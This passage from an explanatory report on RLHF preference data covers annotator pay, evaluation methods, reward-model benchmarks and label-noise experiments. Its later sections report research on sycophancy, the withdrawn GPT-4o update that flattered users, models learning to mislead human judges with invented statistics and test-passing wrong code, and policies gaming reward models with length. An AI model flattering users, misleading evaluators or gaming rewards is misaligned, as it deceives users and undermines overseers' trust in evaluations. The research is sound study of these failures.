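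Laboratories also buy from Mercor's competitors, so their total spending on human data is higher. But much of the money pays for work other than comparisons. Lambert says that human data work now largely consists of writing prompts and difficult tasks, as well as giving preferences. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and on simulated environments in which models practise tasks, rising to a projected $8 billion in 2030. Neither source separates out preference data, so these sums are a better guide to how much laboratories value human expertise than to what comparisons cost.

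### Annotators' pay and conditions

Workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported lower pay than the job adverts offer. A median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week comes to $22,620 a year, and 25% of respondents relied on public assistance. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

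The sample is small and includes people who rate search results, so it does not give a precise wage for comparing chatbot responses. But it suggests that a vendor's hourly price can be a poor guide to what annotators earn.

Better-paid work can also be insecure. Katya, a writer interviewed for the Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), took a job through Mercor writing model answers and the criteria for judging them. She liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped after two days and managers cancelled it a few days later. She was next offered a job assessing chatbot conversations, on a Sunday, with 45 minutes' notice of the introductory meeting. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she worked until she had to sleep.

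On the first project, managers never told Katya whose model she was training or what the model was for. This secrecy makes helpfulness harder to judge, since the best answer for a professional cook may be a poor one for a beginner. Developers who cannot name the product can still tell annotators who its users are.

Time pressure probably makes labels worse. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. These are workers' own accounts, not measurements of their labels, but such conditions could easily cause errors. For instance, an annotator with no time to check the size of a cake tin is likely to pick the response that sounds more complete.

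Paying a fixed sum per comparison creates a similar problem, because annotators who take time to check facts earn less per hour unless the developer rewards accuracy. At $1.30 per comparison, an annotator who takes five minutes on each earns $15.60 an hour, while one who takes two minutes earns $39.

Unclear evaluation metrics are another theme of the survey report. Annotators who think a vendor scores them on agreement with their colleagues have a reason to guess what the majority will choose. The only annotator who looks up an oven temperature may then score lower for being right. Scoring annotators against verified answers, and telling them so, removes this incentive.

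Before setting a budget, a developer can measure the effect of time pressure by giving the same pairs, whose answers have been verified, to two groups of annotators, one with a tight time limit and one with enough time to look things up. If the slower group takes twice as long but catches many more serious errors, the extra time is likely to be worth more than a second hurried label.

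## Measuring what better labels gain

Careful labels are worth paying for only if they produce a better model. The most direct test is to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of responses, one with hurried labels and the other with careful ones, and compare the two copies with each other and with the starting model. Helpfulness and accuracy should be scored separately, because a model that writes clearer answers but makes more mistakes may still get a higher overall score.

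### A test plan

A developer could run four kinds of test, using prompts that do not appear in the training data:

| Test | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human comparisons | 500 prompts, two responses in random order, names of the models hidden | Wins, ties and losses |
| LLM judge | 2,000 or more prompts, each pair judged in both orders | Win rate, with and without an adjustment for length |
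| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers, and fact-checks of some ordinary responses | Answers that became right, answers that became wrong, errors per response |
| Other skills | Mathematics, code and instruction-following tests | Each score before and after training |

A win rate of 55% on 500 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 59%. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 4.4 points. With 100 prompts the margin would be nearly 10 points, so two equally good models could easily produce the same 55%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

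This interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for random variation in training. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained each model three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the win rate across the three runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the method and data. A developer who trains only once on each set of labels could mistake a lucky run for the effect of better labels.

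Ties can also affect how win rates compare. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and LLM judges compared a trained policy with its starting model without knowing which was which. By majority verdict, the trained policy won 63.3% of comparisons and lost 13.3% with the LLM judges, and won 50.7% and lost 8.7% with people. The human win rate was lower because people called more ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the LLM judges' verdicts. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, but reporting only the wins would have been misleading.

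LLM judges are cheap enough to cover thousands of prompts, but developers should check them against people first. Banerjee and colleagues used a judge on 2,048 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the helpfulness comparisons themselves. They agreed with each other on 80% and with the judge on 72% and 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other on only 60% and with the judge on 78% and 66%. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as one more person, although with only 50 comparisons, an observed agreement of 80% is consistent with a true rate from about 67% to 89%.

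Some judges favour whichever response they read first. If swapping the order changes the verdict, the developer can count the pair as a tie.

### Adjusting for length

Judges and annotators often prefer longer responses, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Suppose a new model wins 292 of 500 comparisons, or 58.4%. In 400 of them its response is clearly longer, and it wins 60% of those. In the other 100 the two responses are about the same length, and it wins 52%. That 52% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test does not show whether the new model is better at equal length.

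A statistical model can use all 500 comparisons:

P(new response wins) = σ(q + c × d)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, d is how much longer the new response is, c is how strongly the judge favours length, and q is the new response's advantage apart from length. The win rate at equal length is then σ(q). *Style control* applies the same method to headings, bold text and lists.

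The adjustment has two weaknesses. If the new model's responses are nearly always much longer, few pairs compare responses of equal length, so the estimate depends heavily on the formula. The adjustment can also remove real improvements, since advice about the size of the tin makes an answer about a cake both longer and more useful. Reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together lets readers see how much of the result depends on length.

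### Measuring accuracy

To measure a change in factual accuracy, the model should answer the same questions before and after training. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 60 change from right to wrong and 40 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. If accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin would be almost 4 points. Even with the same questions, reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,000 questions.

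Accuracy on short-answer questions does not show how often long responses contain errors. If each factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with 34 claims has a 50% chance. Fact-checkers should count the errors in whole responses, note which are serious, and record how many claims each response makes. Prompts that contain a user's mistake can test for sycophancy, the subject of the next section.

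Setting limits before seeing the results helps keep a developer from deciding that whichever score went up was the important one. The developer might require a win rate clearly above 50%, a loss of no more than 1 point in factual accuracy, and no large drop in mathematics or code.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Training a policy for every set of labels takes a lot of compute, so developers often test the reward models first. A benchmark contains prompts with better and worse responses, and a reward model's score is the share of cases in which it ranks the better response higher.

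RM-Bench focuses on small errors and misleading style. For its chat questions, it pairs correct responses written by GPT-4o with versions containing inserted errors, sometimes just one changed word. Each response comes in three styles: concise, longer, and longer with formatting such as headings and lists. In the easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the incorrect response does. For example, a hard comparison might pair the correct answer "About 180 °C" with a long, neatly formatted answer recommending 200 °C. A reward model that gave higher scores to long, formatted text would do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

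JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Only correctness counts.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two responses. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green. Models that did best on the original RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on this version.

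No single benchmark is enough to judge a reward model. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on seven newer benchmarks. Of the 20 models with the highest scores, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### Why a high score may not produce a better policy

Reward models have two common uses, and benchmarks predict performance in one much better than in the other. The better-predicted use is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a policy generates several responses and the reward model picks one, without changing the policy. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses to each prompt. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

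They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to around 60, about the same as DPO on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because of the mismatch in base models described earlier.

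Benchmarks use responses written in advance, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones and learns whatever raises its score. Two reward models may rank the benchmark's responses equally well and still have different weaknesses for a policy to exploit.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this with two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward was still rising.

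The explanation may lie in the models' reasoning. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare that reasoning with reference explanations. When RRM-32B chose the right response to a HelpSteer3 prompt, its reasoning missed the main difference between the responses 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example, someone says a presentation went terribly, and the better of two replies is the more sympathetic one. A reward model may choose it because it has bullet points. This choice counts as correct on the benchmark, but a policy trained with this reward model may learn to use bullet points instead of sympathy. The two reward models differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not prove that their reasoning is the cause. However, the researchers also trained reward models to give sound reasons, and these produced better policies than reward models trained only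 to pick the right response.

Length can mislead smaller reward models in particular. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, using an LLM judge with style control. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best policy and kept response length fairly stable. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. The larger model also led to a score about 3 points higher on a mathematics test, while code results were within 1 point.

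### HelpSteer3's reward models

Starting each time from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and on three earlier datasets: HelpSteer2-Preference, INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference. The last two combine existing datasets with labels from both people and language models.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3: multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% |
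| HelpSteer3: general, science and code (English) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3: everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3: code | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The best HelpSteer3 model on each benchmark scores about 5 points above the best earlier dataset, but it is a different model on each. The researchers tried nine combinations of subsets, and picking the highest score after testing favours lucky results. Training on all of HelpSteer3 gains only 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench over HelpSteer2-Preference, which is less than a quarter of its size. Even the 5-point gap on JudgeBench is only 18 of the 350 pairs.

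The multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench comes from the hard comparisons, where it scores 80.0% to the English model's 71.1%. On the easy ones, the English model leads 92.1% to 86.5%. When both responses are concise, each model rates the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response is longer, this falls to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one.

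The training data probably explain much of this difference. In the multilingual comparisons, preferred responses were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones. In the English subsets, they were 8.7% longer for general prompts, 10.6% for science and 19.4% for code. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, but the reward model seems to have learned to reward length itself.

Code shows most clearly how benchmark scores depend on what annotators were asked to judge. The model trained only on code comparisons got 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, little better than guessing. Its annotators were asked to judge correctness, but also whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, which JudgeBench doesn't score. Such labels may still be useful to a programmer who has to maintain the code.

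The code model's 54.8% is weak evidence by itself, since JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs. The code model got 23 right, and the model trained only on science comparisons got 28. On RM-Bench's code questions, the code model scored 65.5%, better than the models trained on the three earlier datasets. The gap between its scores on easy and hard RM-Bench comparisons across all subjects is a stronger sign that it relied on style. It scored 94.0% on the easy ones, the highest of any model in the paper, and 52.2% on the hard ones.

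Combining all the subsets did not beat the best one on either benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subsets teach different style preferences, which are hard to reconcile in a single score. Combining the subsets worked better for their generative reward models. The one trained on everything scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, against 73.4% for the English version and 72.3% for the multilingual one, although the multilingual version still led on RM-Bench.

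The generative models started from a reasoning model with 49 billion parameters. Another, trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same data, scored only 53.4% on JudgeBench. The starting model therefore mattered far more here than the dataset. Generative reward models also need more than 100 times as much computation for each judgement, so Wang and colleagues consider them much less practical for RLHF.

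### How much of HelpSteer3's gain is style

The researchers then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLOO, using three reward models. The baseline was NVIDIA's earlier Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The Arena Hard scores here are win rates against an early version of GPT-4, not adjusted for style.

| Reward model | Its RM-Bench score | Policy's Arena Hard score | Average length on Arena Hard (characters) |
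|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| Baseline | 70.7% | 80.7 | 3,558 |
| English | 79.9% | 87.0 | 10,203 |

The English reward model produced the largest gain, 24.6 points, but the policy trained with it wrote responses more than three times as long as before. The average response went from 0.6 headings to 9 and from 5.5 bold phrases to 20. These responses were far longer than those in the reward model's training data, which suggests that the policy exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher.

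Response length does not explain all of the gains. The multilingual reward model's policy gained 7.4 points while writing slightly shorter responses. The baseline's policy gained 18.3 points with responses 18% longer, though it used over twice as many bold phrases. The English policy scored 6.3 points higher than the baseline's, but its responses were nearly three times as long. On WildBench, another set of user requests, it led by only 1.1 points.

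We cannot find the contribution of style by subtracting one result from another, because the three runs differed in other ways. Each policy was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual policy was trained in other languages, whereas Arena Hard is mostly in English. The English run lasted 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual run and 100 for the baseline, and used a lower learning rate because an earlier attempt had collapsed. A better test would train all three policies on the same prompts for the same number of steps and report style-controlled scores. A person could also cut the irrelevant parts from the English policy's responses and have the judge compare them again.

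Wang and colleagues defend the longer responses, arguing that skipping unneeded material is easier than asking a follow-up question and that beginners may welcome the background. In their example, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The starting model writes a tune with a short explanation. The English policy adds an introduction to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing.

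Some of the added material is wrong. The English policy labels the final note, A4, a whole note, but at the default length it set, A4 is a half note. It also gives the length of an eighth note as an eighth of a beat, but in this tune it is half a beat. The starting model's shorter explanation gets its note lengths right. This is only one example, but a beginner, who is supposed to benefit most from the longer answer, is unlikely to notice such mistakes. The three benchmarks for HelpSteer3's policies measure overall quality and don't score factual accuracy separately, so they cannot show how common these mistakes are.

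### Experiments that change only the labels

None of these results isolates label quality. HelpSteer3 differs from the earlier datasets in its prompts, responses and size, as well as its labels. Its policies also differ in their training prompts and settings. Banerjee and colleagues controlled more of these factors by comparing human datasets with the same number of examples and the same training settings. One widely used dataset gave much worse results than another, even after they restricted its topics and removed duplicates. But the prompts and responses still differed, so poor labels are only one possible cause.

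Prompts alone can make a large difference to training results. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting unclear prompts improved the results of preference training. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), training on a selected 10% of prompts worked better than training on the full set, with human labels in both cases. A new dataset could therefore beat an old one because it has better prompts, even if its labels are no more reliable.

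Several experiments in 2026 avoided this problem by keeping the prompts and responses fixed and reversing some labels at random. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons, following a test that *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduced. They measured each policy's win rate against a policy trained with DPO on the original labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

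| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Luo and colleagues: RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| *TUR-DPO*: DPO on GSM8K | 58.7% | 56.2% | 47.6% | 42.1% |

With ordinary DPO, reversing 10% of labels lowered performance by 4.1 points in one experiment and 2.5 in the other, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 16 in both. The labels in Luo's dataset came from GPT-4, and a reward model judged the results, so the figures may not apply exactly to human labels or human judges.

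The second row shows that a different training method can prevent the loss. Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. It uses the label as given at a weight of 1, ignores it at 0.5, and reverses it at 0. Every label starts at 1, and the method lowers the weight when the label strongly conflicts with the policy's preference. In these runs it identified only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct, but this was enough to keep the win rate up.

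RW-DPO works because random errors contradict what the policy has learned from the other labels. When most annotators make the same error, the method may instead give less weight to the few correct labels.

Experiments that reverse labels also show that wrong labels can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving by the time 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one. As labels got worse, the correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

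Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and checked the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking this way helped less as the labels got worse. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, the picks were no better than random. Yet the scores that the reward model trained on those labels gave its own picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

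It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of pairs, choosing either those with the largest difference in scores or those with the smallest. Errors on the clearest pairs left the signal mostly intact, but errors on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. People are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so experiments with random errors may understate the harm. Spending money on careful labels for close pairs may therefore be more useful than spreading it evenly.

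Better use of existing human labels can improve reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes reward models trained on the same MultiPref pairs, each labeled by four people. Using agreement among annotators to measure the strength of each preference raised the RewardBench score by 3.0 points. Using annotators' own reports of strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Developers who buy several labels per pair to reduce errors may therefore also be able to use them to train the reward model on how much each preference matters.

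The closest thing to a test of corrected labels comes from medicine. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares a model trained on the original answers to a clinical scoring task with the same model trained on revised answers. The model trained on revised answers agreed better with physicians. But each question had a correct score, so the result concerns the accuracy of an answer key and does not show how better preference comparisons would affect helpfulness.

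The reversal experiments show what a developer loses when labels get worse, which is not quite the same as what careful annotators would add. To measure the gain from careful annotators, a developer could extend the last section's comparison of hurried and unhurried annotators to about 5,000 pairs and train on both sets of labels. Training three policies on each set, with identical settings, would show whether the difference between the sets is larger than the variation between runs. The judges who compare the policies' responses would also need to check facts. If they miss the same errors as the hurried annotators, the policies trained on careful labels could make far fewer mistakes and still win only half of the comparisons.

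## When preferred answers become less accurate

A policy can make more mistakes even as its answers are preferred more often. It may learn to agree with users who are wrong, to argue persuasively for wrong answers, or to exploit errors in the reward model. It may also lose skills that the comparisons never covered. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Agreeing with users who are wrong

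*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic response agrees with the user instead of explaining that muscle cannot turn into fat.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Lack of knowledge does not explain all of these failures, because the assistants could identify who wrote 15 famous poems but frequently repeated the error when a user credited a poem to someone else.

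To find out whether human labels encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then used these features to predict which responses annotators preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also increased that chance.

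The same labels therefore rewarded both agreement and truth. Shapira and colleagues work out when training will favour agreement. They start from the ideal solution described earlier, which multiplies each response's probability by a weight, exp(r/β), and divides by Z. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the β here, so a larger β there means stronger training.) On a prompt where the user is wrong, the share of responses that endorse the mistake changes by:

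change in agreement = covariance(agreement, weight) / Z

Agreement is 1 for a response that endorses the mistake and 0 for any other. The covariance is over responses from the starting policy, and it is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average weight than corrections. The new share of agreement is the average of agreement × weight, divided by Z. Because Z is the average weight, the old share equals average agreement × average weight, divided by Z. The new share minus the old share is therefore the covariance divided by Z.

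When training is light (β is large), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Agreement then rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections, and falls if they have a lower one. Under stronger training, the highest-scoring responses count for much more, and agreement can change in the opposite direction.

Suppose the starting policy endorses a mistake 20% of the time, and all its corrections get a reward of 0. Four-fifths of the endorsements are tactful. Annotators prefer these to a correction 60% of the time, so tactful endorsements get a reward of 0.41. The rest are blatantly false. Annotators prefer these only 1% of the time, so they get a reward of −4.6. Overall, annotators prefer the correction in 52% of comparisons, and corrections also have a higher mean reward, at 0 compared with −0.60 for endorsements.

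Training with β = 10 lowers agreement from 20% to 19%, but agreement rises to 23% with β = 1, 31% with β = 0.5, and 50% with β = 0.25. Training soon eliminates the blatant falsehoods, and the tactful ones that remain receive higher rewards than the corrections. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected sycophancy to fall.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement. They took questions with known answers and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the assistant's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The reward models gave the supportive responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

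The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of several responses. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The 30–40% is a rough estimate because the reward models had only about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and the two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content.

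The theorem also leads to a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every response that endorses a false claim:

penalty = β × log(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections)

If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the example with β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.29 would keep agreement at 20%. The resulting policy stays closer to the ordinary RLHF result than any other policy that avoids an increase in agreement. But the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement with false claims, and a policy in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked among responses.

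Labelers may prefer responses that agree with the user out of kindness, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is common, models should become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. The conjecture fits the large preference for agreement that Chatbot Arena users showed when they were wrong about moral or personal matters, but nobody has tested it by changing only who labels the responses.

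### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

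Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on standard tests, users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results and other metrics are good.

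Thumbs-up ratings come from users judging replies to their own messages, one reply at a time, so the episode is weaker evidence about trained annotators who compare two responses to someone else's question. But it shows that a reward can make a model worse even when the model appears to improve in a trial with users.

OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since run a controlled test in which they gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so severe sycophancy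 is not inevitable in a modern assistant.

### Arguing well for wrong answers

Annotators may also approve a wrong answer because it comes with a convincing argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

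In the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments.

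The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. They trained the general reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and the task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
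|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts on the reading answers were less accurate than random guessing. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed every test the programmers wrote, whereas incorrect programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one reading answer, the trained model invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for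 agreeing.

However, the training setup had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reward little except persuasion.

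Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the other two models or repeat the human evaluation.

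The figures from Wen and colleagues therefore probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are more informative about questions that neither the policy nor the reward model can answer. A developer can avoid many such cases by giving both models the documents that the annotators used. Otherwise, the reward model may learn only what a good argument looks like, even if the labels are excellent.

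### Training too hard against the reward model

*Overoptimisation* happens when training continues to raise the reward model's score after the real quality of the responses has begun to fall. Measuring this would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model scored the policies' responses.

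The smaller models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The measured curves for true quality fitted these formulas:

Best-of-N sampling: quality = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Larger reward models had a smaller b. As an illustration, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-N sampling gives its greatest gain, 1 point, at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.75 points.

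Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons why responses turn out worse than the reward model predicts. First, the reward model makes random errors, so some responses are selected because their scores are too high by chance. Under simple assumptions, this makes the true gain smaller than the predicted one but does not make quality fall. Second, quality falls when the policy moves beyond the kind of text in the reward model's training data, for example by writing ever longer responses.

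Reward models improved with more comparisons, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved a reward model substantially, but training it on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training but overoptimised by about the same amount.

The problem also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

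*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how much preference data is enough. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 12%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under either one.

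In Aouad and colleagues' theory, how far a policy can safely move, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. A developer who buys more labels could lose the benefit by then letting the policy move much further. The researchers selected and reweighted existing responses in their tests rather than training a policy, and all their labels came from a model.

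The policy that collapsed while its reward was rising, described in the last section, suggests that overoptimisation is still a practical problem.

### Losing skills that nobody compared

Preference training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. If the comparisons include no translation, the model can get worse at translation without lowering its reward. Preference training made InstructGPT worse at translation and reading comprehension, as described earlier, and at HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

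Continuing to train the model to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning recovered much, but not all, of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on translation and on DROP and SQuAD, which test reading comprehension. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. The penalty limits every change to the policy's responses, whereas the added text specifically maintains its ability to predict text.

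Recent models do not show a consistent loss of accuracy. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that chat training improved performance in mathematics and code, although the Nemotron-Cascade experiments suggest that a poor reward model can still limit performance in mathematics. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on all these skills in one stage, which gives each skill its own reward instead of relying on text from earlier training to preserve it.

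Accuracy can also fall when developers train for a particular style. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers should therefore repeat their accuracy tests after any change of tone, even one that seems unrelated to facts.

### Whether better labels would be enough

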